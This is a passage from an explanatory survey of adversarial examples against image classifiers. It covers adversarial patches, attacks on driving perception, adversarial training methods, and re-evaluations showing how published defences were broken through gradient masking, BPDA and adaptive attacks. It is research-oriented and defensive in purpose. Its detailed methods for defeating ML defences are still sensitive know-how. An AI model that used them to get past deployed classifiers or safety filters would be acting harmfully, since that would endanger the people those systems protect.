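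Brown and colleagues think the patch exploits how ImageNet labels pictures. A photograph may contain several things but has only one correct label, so a network has to learn which item is most salient, and the patch is more salient than any real object. The patch did work much better than a picture of an actual toaster, which fits this explanation, but they did not test it directly. The printed patch also fooled a third-party phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

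### From a wrong label to a wrong turn

A vehicle can sometimes recover from a misread image, because its software also tracks objects across many frames and plans a path before controlling the car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites Wang and others, who found that attacks causing more than 70% misdetection in one component can have no effect on the behaviour of the full system. But it also cites Sato and others, whose patches on the road surface made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane faster than a driver could react.

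Simulators allow tests of the complete loop from camera to steering. *AD2* tested three attacks on two driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator: blur from sound waves that disturb the camera, electromagnetic interference, and a bounded digital perturbation that adds ghost objects. The attacks lowered driving scores by up to 99%. This is strong evidence about the two agents, but not about a car on a road. Only the ghost objects are adversarial examples of the kind described so far.

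*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes tests in simulation and with a real vehicle at a test site. Researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and an autonomous vehicle's perception system then judged part of it to be closer than it was. The university describes the error as large enough to trigger braking, but does not report that a car actually braked. The failure was in estimating depth from paired cameras, not in classification. Older, non-AI algorithms made the same error, and ordinary striped fences can cause it.

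### Texture and shape

Fooling images had suggested that networks respond more to parts and surface patterns than to whole objects. Geirhos and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made these images with style transfer, which repaints one image with the texture of another, and had people and networks sort them into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, and 42.9% for AlexNet.

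The ImageNet test set could not have revealed this preference for texture, because in an ordinary photograph of a cat both the outline and the fur indicate a cat. The network's design does not force the preference either. Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every picture had the texture of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The share of shape decisions rose to about 81%.

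Much larger networks have moved in the same direction without that special training set. Dehghani and colleagues (2023) reported in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* that their largest model made 87% of its decisions by shape, about nine percentage points below people. The preference for texture was therefore real in the networks of the 2010s but not permanent. A high share of shape decisions does not by itself show how well a network would withstand PGD.

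### Changes that the network misses

The usual adversarial example exposes excessive sensitivity, where the network's answer changes although the picture's meaning does not. Jacobsen and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied the reverse error. They built an invertible classifier, which can be run backwards to recover an image from the network's full internal description of it. Only part of that description determines the class scores. They combined this part from one image with the remainder from another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first, so the classifier had ignored nearly everything a person would use to tell the two apart.

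Small perturbations can exploit this error too. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits so that people read them as different digits, while keeping the changes within the size limit that robust networks had been trained to withstand. The networks kept the original label, as they had been trained to do. Some had a mathematical proof that no change within that limit would alter their answer, which guaranteed that they would misclassify these altered digits.

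The standard measure of robust accuracy counts a network as correct when it keeps its original label, even if the perturbation has changed the true class of the image. The problem is worst on MNIST, where perturbation budgets as large as 0.3 or 0.4 of the pixel range are common and a few strokes separate one digit from another.

### Photographs that nobody altered

In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks and colleagues looked for failures among real photographs. They collected pictures of 200 ImageNet classes from the web, discarded those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, and kept 7,500 of the rest as a test set called ImageNet-A. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, scored about 2%. The score is low partly because the selection removed the easy pictures, but it also shows that the two networks fail on many of the same photographs, much as adversarial examples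 made for one network often fool another.

These pictures are not adversarial examples as defined earlier, because nobody perturbed them. Newer models classify most of them correctly. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored about 77% in 2021. Google's CoCa scored 90.2% a year later, without training on ImageNet's labels.

Larger and more varied test sets would have uncovered many of the failures in this section without any attack. These include the drop in accuracy under random rotation, the mistakes on ImageNet-A, and the preference for texture over shape, which images whose texture and shape indicate different classes are enough to reveal. But only a search finds the faint perturbations that cause errors.

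Progress on difficult photographs does not remove these failures either. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* reports that PGD still made the answers of LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures and uses a version of CLIP to process them, less accurate. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision started from a lower accuracy but lost less of it, particularly when PGD was allowed to change the images more, so the two models' ordinary scores did not predict which one would hold up better.

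## How does adversarial training work?

Adversarial training computes attacks on a network while it is still learning and trains it to label the altered images correctly. Szegedy and colleagues tried mixing adversarial images into the training data in 2013, but their L-BFGS search was too slow for extensive experiments. FGSM made the idea practical because it needs much less computation.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to minimise a mixture of two losses:

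α·loss(x) + (1 − α)·loss(x + ε·sign(∇ₓloss(x)))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image, and the second is the loss on its FGSM version with the same correct label. The experiments in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used an α of 0.5 and tried no other values. The gradient used to perturb each image is computed with the network's current weights, so the perturbations change as the network trains.

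On MNIST digits, with ε = 0.25, this training cut the error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also slightly reduced a large network's error on unaltered digits, from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%. A network trained instead on digits with each pixel randomly raised or lowered by ε still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, because random noise rarely produces a difficult example. The only attack tested was FGSM, which was also used in training, so these results could not show how the network would perform against a stronger attack.

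### The linear case

For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation has an exact formula, so it is possible to see what the training does to each weight. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the classifier is right and grows as the score moves further to the correct side. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can lower it by at most ε‖w‖₁, so

worst-case margin = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

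In an example with two features, w = (1, −2), x = (0.5, −0.2), b = 0, y = +1 and ε = 0.1. The ordinary margin is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The attacker lowers the first feature to 0.4 and raises the second to −0.1, so the margin falls to 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The formula also gives 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. The attack raises the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), from 0.34 to 0.44. Adversarial training minimises the loss after the attack.

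The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles a common weight penalty called ℓ1 regularisation, which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep weights small. The penalty, however, sits outside the loss and pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, however well the classifier is doing. In adversarial training the term sits inside the loss. If m is the worst-case margin, the gradient for weight wᵢ is

(ε·sign(wᵢ) − y·xᵢ) / (1 + eᵐ)

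The factor 1/(1 + eᵐ) is 0.35 at m = 0.6 and 0.0025 at m = 6, so the pull towards zero fades once the classifier gets an image right by a wide margin. In practice, Goodfellow and colleagues found that an ℓ1 penalty with a coefficient of only 0.0025 on a network's first layer left it with more than 5% error on its training digits, while adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well.

The bracket in the formula determines which weights shrink. For the first feature above it is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so a training step increases w₁. For the second it is −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1, and w₂ becomes more negative. Both weights grow in size because both features are larger than ε. Had the second feature been −0.05, the bracket would have been −0.05 and w₂ would have moved towards zero. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can reverse the sign of a feature that small, so the training reduces the classifier's reliance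 on it, even if it predicts the label perfectly on unaltered data. (With many training images, the average over all of them decides.)

### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues dropped the clean half of the mixture and stated the goal as a single optimisation problem:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for all the network's weights. In the inner problem, the maximum, the weights are fixed and the attacker looks for the permitted perturbation that makes the loss as high as possible. In the outer problem, the trainer chooses weights that make this worst-case loss low on average. If the worst-case loss for an image is close to zero, no perturbation within the budget can change its label. PGD only approximates the maximum, so the loss computed during training may be lower than the true worst case.

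The training loop runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Add a random perturbation within the budget to each image.
3. With the weights fixed, run PGD on each image. Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 for CIFAR-10, within a budget of 8/255, and 40 steps of 0.01 for MNIST, within a budget of 0.3.
4. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
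5. Move the weights a small step in the direction opposite that gradient.
6. Throw the perturbations away and go on to the next batch.

When an image comes up again in training, the attack starts from a new random point and the network has changed. Mądry and colleagues therefore saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times on the same batch.

Step 4 treats the perturbation as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights and will shift when they change. The justification is a result called Danskin's theorem. A small change in the weights affects the worst-case loss directly, and also indirectly by moving the worst perturbation, δ\*. But δ\* is a maximum, so small permitted moves away from it hardly change the loss, and the indirect effect drops out. What remains is

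gradient of the worst-case loss = gradient of loss(θ, x + δ\*, y) with respect to θ, with δ\* held fixed

This holds exactly when the loss is smooth and only one perturbation attains the maximum. Real networks have kinks in their loss, and PGD stops at local maxima. Mądry and colleagues argue that a step still lowers the loss on the adversarial image that PGD found, and in their runs the loss on adversarial training images fell steadily. But the argument depends on the attack getting close to a maximum. If it stops well short, the update can lower the loss at that point without lowering the worst-case loss.

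### What the first PGD-trained networks achieved

The table gives the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017, at a budget of 8/255. The wide network's layers are ten times as wide as the simple network's.

| Network | Trained on | Unaltered images | FGSM | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | unaltered images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Simple | FGSM images | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
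| Simple | PGD images | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | unaltered images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Training on FGSM images produced networks that looked almost immune to FGSM but had no resistance to PGD, a stronger attack. Both networks did better on FGSM images than on unaltered ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label to the network, an effect known as label leaking. Training on PGD images gave lower scores on FGSM images but real resistance to PGD. Mądry and colleagues still called the 45.8% accuracy against PGD "far from satisfactory".

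Network size, or capacity, matters in adversarial training because the task is harder than ordinary training. An ordinary classifier needs a boundary that separates the training images, while a robust one has to separate the whole box of permitted alterations around each image, which may take a much more complicated boundary. On MNIST, very small networks could learn to read ordinary digits, but when trained against PGD they gave the same answer for every digit. On CIFAR-10, widening the layers raised clean accuracy by 2.5 percentage points for the standard network and 7.9 for the PGD-trained network, though the PGD-trained network's accuracy under PGD rose only 2.1 points. Later studies reviewed in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) found substantially higher robust accuracy in larger, carefully designed networks. The paper itself examines an approach meant to require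 less computation, in which a small network is trained to imitate a large robust one.

The method did much better on MNIST, where accuracy stayed at about 89% even under repeated PGD attacks, while a standard network fell to 6.4% under FGSM alone. Mądry and colleagues could inspect the robust network's weights because the network was small. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight, so the layer did little more than set pixel values below a threshold to zero. This erases small changes to the black background of a digit. Photographs have few pixels that are simply ink or no ink, which may partly explain why the MNIST result did not carry over. Thresholds alone were not enough even for digits. When the researchers built similar features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

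### TRADES: weighing two kinds of error

The wide PGD-trained network misclassified 12.7% of unaltered images and 54.2% of images under attack. The difference, 41.5% of the test set, consists of pictures that it classified correctly until someone perturbed them. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made this split the basis of a training method:

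robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the network misclassifies. Boundary error is the share of images that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a decision boundary, so a permitted perturbation can push them across it.

Lowering a classifier's error on unmodified inputs (natural error) can raise its error under attack (robust error), and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues give an example with points on a line from 0 to 1, where the correct label alternates between two classes in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but an attacker can push any point into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label has a natural error of 50%, and because no perturbation changes its output, its robust error is also 50%. The example proves that the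 two errors can conflict, but real images are not striped in this way, so it leaves open how large the conflict is for them.

Their method, TRADES, minimises

loss(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(f(x), f(x + δ))

where f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. (The original notation has 1/λ in place of β.) The first term rewards correct labels on unaltered images. The second compares the network's output on an image with its output on the worst altered version, and penalises any difference. It pushes the decision boundary away from the images and does not use the correct label, so it can also be computed for unlabelled pictures. Because the two outputs are identical at δ = 0, the gradient there is zero, and the attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy.

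The number β sets the weight of the second term. In the striped example, β close to zero gives the classifier that follows the stripes, and a very large β gives the one that always assigns the same label. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. As β went from 0.1 to 1, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 26.5% to 44.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising β further to 5 increased robust accuracy by only another six points, to 50.6%, and lowered clean accuracy by five points. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by just a quarter of a point over the same range of β.

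With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 56.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues under the same attack. It also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions. Its large advantage over plain PGD training seemed smaller after other researchers examined when each training run had stopped.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tested the network throughout training. At epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training set) the program cut the learning rate, the size of each weight update. Robust accuracy on test images jumped to 56.8% shortly afterwards, then declined to 48.6% by the end, while the loss on adversarial training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting, and found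 it on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Best robust accuracy during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

This rarely happens in standard training. Even when a large network fits its training images perfectly, its accuracy on new images usually keeps improving or levels off, so people had got used to training for as long as they could.

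The simplest remedy is to stop early. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the weights that scored best. A ResNet-18 chosen this way was only 0.2 percentage points less robust than the best checkpoint from the run. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached 57.7% robust accuracy on the network and attack used for TRADES, slightly above the 56.6% for TRADES, which had also used an early checkpoint. They chose the checkpoint for that comparison by its test score, which slightly inflates the result, but the small gap in the ResNet-18 experiment suggests that this made little difference. Most of the apparent advantage of TRADES over plain PGD training therefore came from early stopping.

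Rice and colleagues also tried other standard remedies for overfitting, including weight penalties, blanking out part of each training image, and blending pairs of images, but none of these beat early stopping when training ran to the end. Lowering the learning rate gradually only made the decline in robustness smoother. Wider networks were more robust both at their best and at the end of training, but they still lost robustness between the two. The one clear gain came from adding 500,000 extra images with machine-made labels and stopping early, which raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 53.1% to 59.8%.

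Later remedies include averaging the weights over many training steps and adversarial weight perturbation, which *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) lists among the methods that need no extra data. Before computing each update, adversarial weight perturbation shifts both the image and the weights in the direction that raises the loss, so training favours weights that still work well when changed slightly. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* describes early stopping and weight averaging as only partial remedies.

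Researchers have not settled the cause of robust overfitting. Empirical studies point to training that ends in a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss considerably, and to networks memorising individual images that they cannot classify robustly by any general rule. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) focuses instead on features that several classes share. It also reports that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is severe at larger budgets such as 8/255 and much milder at 2/255, a pattern that any explanation has to fit. This is consistent with memorisation, since a larger budget allows more altered versions of each training image for the network to fit, but it does not rule out the other explanations.

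### What the inner attack costs

A ten-step PGD attack takes ten forward-and-backward passes per image, and the weight update takes one more, so a training step takes eleven passes, compared with one in standard training. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that adversarial training is more than ten times slower than standard training. The attack steps also have to run one after another.

When Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) ran Mądry and colleagues' code on their own hardware for *Fast is better than free*, training a CIFAR-10 network with a seven-step attack took about 83 hours. "Free" adversarial training took about 11 hours. It saves time by getting the gradients for the weights and the image from the same backward pass, and it repeats each batch several times so that the perturbation can build up.

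Wong and colleagues returned to FGSM, which needs two passes per image instead of eleven, and reached 45% accuracy under a strong PGD attack in about six minutes. The headline comparison with 83 hours exaggerates FGSM's contribution, because they also used a different network, lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and falls over a short run. With the same techniques, seven-step PGD training reached 45% in about 17 minutes. In a longer, 69-minute run, PGD training reached 50.7%, while their best FGSM run reached 46.1%. One-step training was therefore fast and nearly as effective, which was still surprising because it had given no resistance to PGD in earlier experiments.

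### Catastrophic overfitting

The robustness of networks trained on FGSM images depended on where the attack started and how far it moved. Wong and colleagues first trained a network on ordinary FGSM images, computed from the unaltered picture with a step of 8/255. Its accuracy was 85.2% on clean images and 0.00% under PGD. When they started each FGSM step from a random point within the perturbation budget, accuracy under PGD rose to 44.0%. Lengthening the step to 10/255 raised it to 46.1%, but a step of 16/255 brought it back to 0.00%.

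The step length could matter because it affects which perturbations the network is trained on. Under a budget of 8/255, a step of 16/255 always leaves the change to a pixel value at +8/255 or −8/255 after projection, wherever it began. With a step of 10/255, a change that starts at −8/255 and moves up ends at +2/255. Wong and colleagues suggest that a network trained only on perturbations at the limits of the budget adapts to those and remains vulnerable to those in between.

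In catastrophic overfitting, a network suddenly loses its resistance to PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while the network still resisted FGSM. Unlike in robust overfitting, resistance to PGD disappears on the training images too. The FGSM loss alone does not reveal the collapse. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists catastrophic overfitting among the four main obstacles to using adversarial training, along with training time, unfairness and the trade-off with clean accuracy.

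Recent explanations look at different stages of the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a few "abnormal" training images that appear beforehand, for which the FGSM step lowers the loss instead of raising it. The loss around these images has become so curved that the gradient at the starting point no longer indicates where the harmful perturbations are. Training on the result then teaches the network nothing about those perturbations, a failure that the argument from Danskin's theorem does not rule out.

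*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapsed network to one with a backdoor, a hidden pattern that an attacker has trained a network to answer in a fixed way. The comparison suggests that the network has learned to respond to the FGSM pattern itself. This account fits well with the finding by Mądry and colleagues that some networks scored higher on FGSM images than on clean ones. The work on weight drift compared a network's weights, every 100 batches, with a running average of its recent weights, and found that they were moving in a direction that the training objective does not reflect. These accounts are compatible, but none yet shows which change starts the others.

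Early stopping can rescue part of a failed run. Wong and colleagues tested the network against PGD on a small batch of training images and stopped at the first sharp drop in accuracy. Plain FGSM training then reached 38.9% robust accuracy, but only 71.1% clean accuracy. A random start makes collapse less likely, but collapse can still occur at some learning rates or lengths of training. *SORA* (2026) groups the later methods into those that add more noise, those that adapt the step size to each image or stage of training, and those that penalise warning signs such as abnormal examples. Some add almost no computation. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) adapts the norm that limits the one-step attack, which takes 1.02 times the computation of FGSM training. The method reached 49.62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack when combined with a noisy start and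 an added term that rewards consistent outputs, within half a point of the best one-step methods in the same comparison.

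## How can a defence be shown to work?

Robust accuracy measured with attacks is only an upper bound on true robustness, since a better attack may succeed on images where earlier ones failed. A proof gives a lower bound, but proofs are hard to obtain. Most researchers have therefore relied on attacks, and many published defences looked strong only because the attacks used to test them were weak.

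### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first. While training both, Papernot and colleagues divided the logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax function turned them into probabilities. They set T back to 1 when the second network classified new images.

Training at a temperature of 100 makes the logits about 100 times larger, and they stay that large after training, when they are no longer divided by the temperature. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) found that on MNIST digits, the absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

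Such large logits can make the computed gradient zero. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct one has a logit 5 higher than the other. The incorrect class then has a probability of about 0.7%, and the gradient of the loss, which is proportional to that probability, is small but usable. If both logits are 100 times larger, the difference is 500 and the probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷. In 32-bit arithmetic, this probability rounds to zero, and so does the gradient. But multiplying both logits by 100 doesn't move the decision boundary.

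Papernot and colleagues had used an attack that changed a few pixels at a time and took its gradients from the logits, before the softmax. This avoided the vanishing gradient, but the attack gave as much weight to a very unlikely class as to the most likely one, and the larger logits made this flaw much worse. Carlini and Wagner instead used the gradient of the output probabilities, and divided the logits by T before computing it. These changes, along with a small one to how the attack chose pixels, raised its success rate against the distilled network from 0.45% to 96.4%. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network, so distillation had added no security.

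### How gradients get masked

Defensive distillation is a case of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker but leaves the adversarial examples in place. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) looked for gradient masking in nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six completely and one partly.

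Some of the defences contained a step with no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, so a small change to the pixel usually leaves the encoding unchanged and the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output, but replaced it with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. They called this backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. For a filter that returns nearly the same image, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the filter did nothing.

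Other defences randomly altered the image or the network each time, so a gradient computed for one random draw was of little use for the next. Attackers can instead average the gradient over many draws, the method that had produced the 3D-printed turtle. A third group of defences ran a long optimisation loop before classifying, and gradients tend to vanish or explode when propagated back through such a loop. The attacker can approximate the loop with BPDA, or search only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

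The table compares reported accuracies with those under the new attacks.

| Defence | What it does | Reported | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | Turns pixel values into rows of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | As above | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
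| Input transformations (ImageNet) | Rebuild the image, for example from patches of clean pictures | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | Moves the image towards a more probable one | 46% | 9% |

The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack, as they had claimed. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the defence weaker. The attack used in training was too weak against the encoding, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

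Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of gradient masking:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks do not.
- A larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

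Each of these would be impossible, or at least very odd, if the gradient attack were working properly. With no limit on the size of the change, for instance, an attacker could replace the picture with one of another class. The second sign had already appeared in the original tests of thermometer encoding, where adversarial images made for a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

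Researchers then began to treat a defence as free of masking if it showed none of the five signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that this is a mistake, particularly for defences that inject random noise, because the list does not cover every case. Athalye and colleagues had already said that the list was incomplete.

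### Attacks designed for one defence

After 2018, many researchers concluded that they should test each defence with an adaptive attack, one designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Such tests were rare in 2017 and nearly universal by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Most had been published with adaptive tests, but new attacks still lowered the accuracy of all thirteen.

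The defence k-Winners-Take-All masked gradients on purpose. In each layer it kept only the largest activations, the top tenth in the strongest version, and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which activations are kept, so the loss jumps abruptly, and the gradient on one side of a jump gives no information about the loss on the other. The original paper reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the defence was combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it by averaging the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image, which smooths out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

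Another defence tried to detect adversarial images instead of classifying them correctly. It added noise to each image and rejected the image if the logits shifted too much. Its inventors reported a detection rate of 71.4%. PGD tends to produce images that the classifier labels with abnormally high confidence, while minimum-norm attacks produce images abnormally close to a decision boundary, and the detector can pick up either abnormality. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for a perturbation that made the logits match those of a real photograph from another class and kept them matched when noise was added. This attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector never rejected the images.

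None of the thirteen attacks needed a new technique. The difficulty was working out which part of each defence mattered and choosing a loss that would actually cause an error when maximised. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein published an automated test the same year. Hand-designed attacks take skill and time, and their results are hard to compare, so AutoAttack runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every network. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them:

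1. APGD-CE is an untargeted form of PGD that maximises the usual loss. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, so nobody has to choose a step size.
2. APGD-T uses the same search to aim at particular wrong classes, with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR).
3. FAB-T looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary into a chosen class.
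4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error.

Each attack runs only on the images that withstood the ones before it. In its simpler, untargeted form, the DLR loss is

DLR = −(z_y − highest z among the other classes) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the logit of the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so the inflated logits of defensive distillation would not hide its gradient. Square Attack provides a further check, because it can succeed where gradients are useless.

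RobustBench, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues launched in 2020, ranks networks by their AutoAttack scores at fixed budgets. It accepts only networks that have generally nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude the three sources of masking that Athalye and colleagues found. The leaderboard can also replace an AutoAttack score with a lower one if a better attack is found. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as RobustBench's standard tool.

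### A defence that scored well

In August 2024 a new kind of defence seemed to match the best adversarially trained networks without any adversarial training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, made four copies of each CIFAR image at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, added random noise, shifts and colour changes, and trained a network to classify the four copies together. The idea came from the human eye, which constantly moves and receives images of the same object at different levels of sharpness.

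They also found that an attack on the network's final answer hardly affected its earlier layers. When an attack made the network label a dog as a car, a small classifier attached to a middle layer usually still gave "dog". So they attached classifiers to many layers and combined the answers with a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax first adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then gives each class its third-highest score across the layers, so one badly fooled layer cannot determine the result.

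Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. Adding light adversarial training raised these to about 78% and 51%. The best leaderboard scores they cited were 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. Their CIFAR-10 figures came from only 128 test images, so the margin of error is roughly plus or minus eight points. They used the version of AutoAttack for randomised networks, which averages over the randomness, but RobustBench's rules would have excluded the defence because it is random.

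Perturbations computed against the network often resembled the target class, as they do for many robust networks, which made the result more convincing. But Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking. They plotted the loss around an image and saw many sharp spikes, which mostly disappeared when the researchers fixed the random choices.

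They also tested the attack itself, using a method devised by Zimmermann and colleagues. The tester retrains the network's last layer so that every image has an adversarial example nearby, and then runs the attack. An attack that misses these planted examples is too weak to trust. The attack from the original evaluation found them for only 60% of images.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the defence with its released code and attacked 100 test images, improving the attack one step at a time:

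| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient also averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from computing the perturbation with CrossMax removed, then applying it to the full defence. CrossMax had made adversarial examples harder to find, as the inflated logits did in distillation. All the attack techniques were at least four years old.

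The first version of this re-evaluation contained an error. It ran the attack in up to 20 rounds, and in each round it measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reran the code and found perturbations of 8/255 after one round, about 16/255 after two and 31/255 after four. After 20 rounds they could reach 160/255, which is easy to see. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake. The figures in the table come from their corrected version, for which they saved the altered images to disk and checked them with a separate program.

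Researchers still disagree somewhat about how much robustness the defence provides. Zhang and colleagues could not attack the strongest networks in the original paper, which combined several training runs, because neither the networks nor their training code were public. Fort attacked a stronger version than the first re-evaluation did and reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, still less than half of the 48% first reported. He also argued that some successful attacks had changed what the picture showed, because a lecture audience tended to agree with the network's new classification. This is weak evidence, because the audience saw two images and chose from a short list of classes.

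### Do the published scores hold up?

If AutoAttack could overstate one defence's accuracy by 50 points, it might be overstating others. Scionis and colleagues give some reassurance about adversarially trained networks. They built ensembles from a pool of minimum-norm attacks, using a program that repeatedly gave more computation to whichever attack improved the estimate most per unit of computation. They chose the ensembles on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per network.

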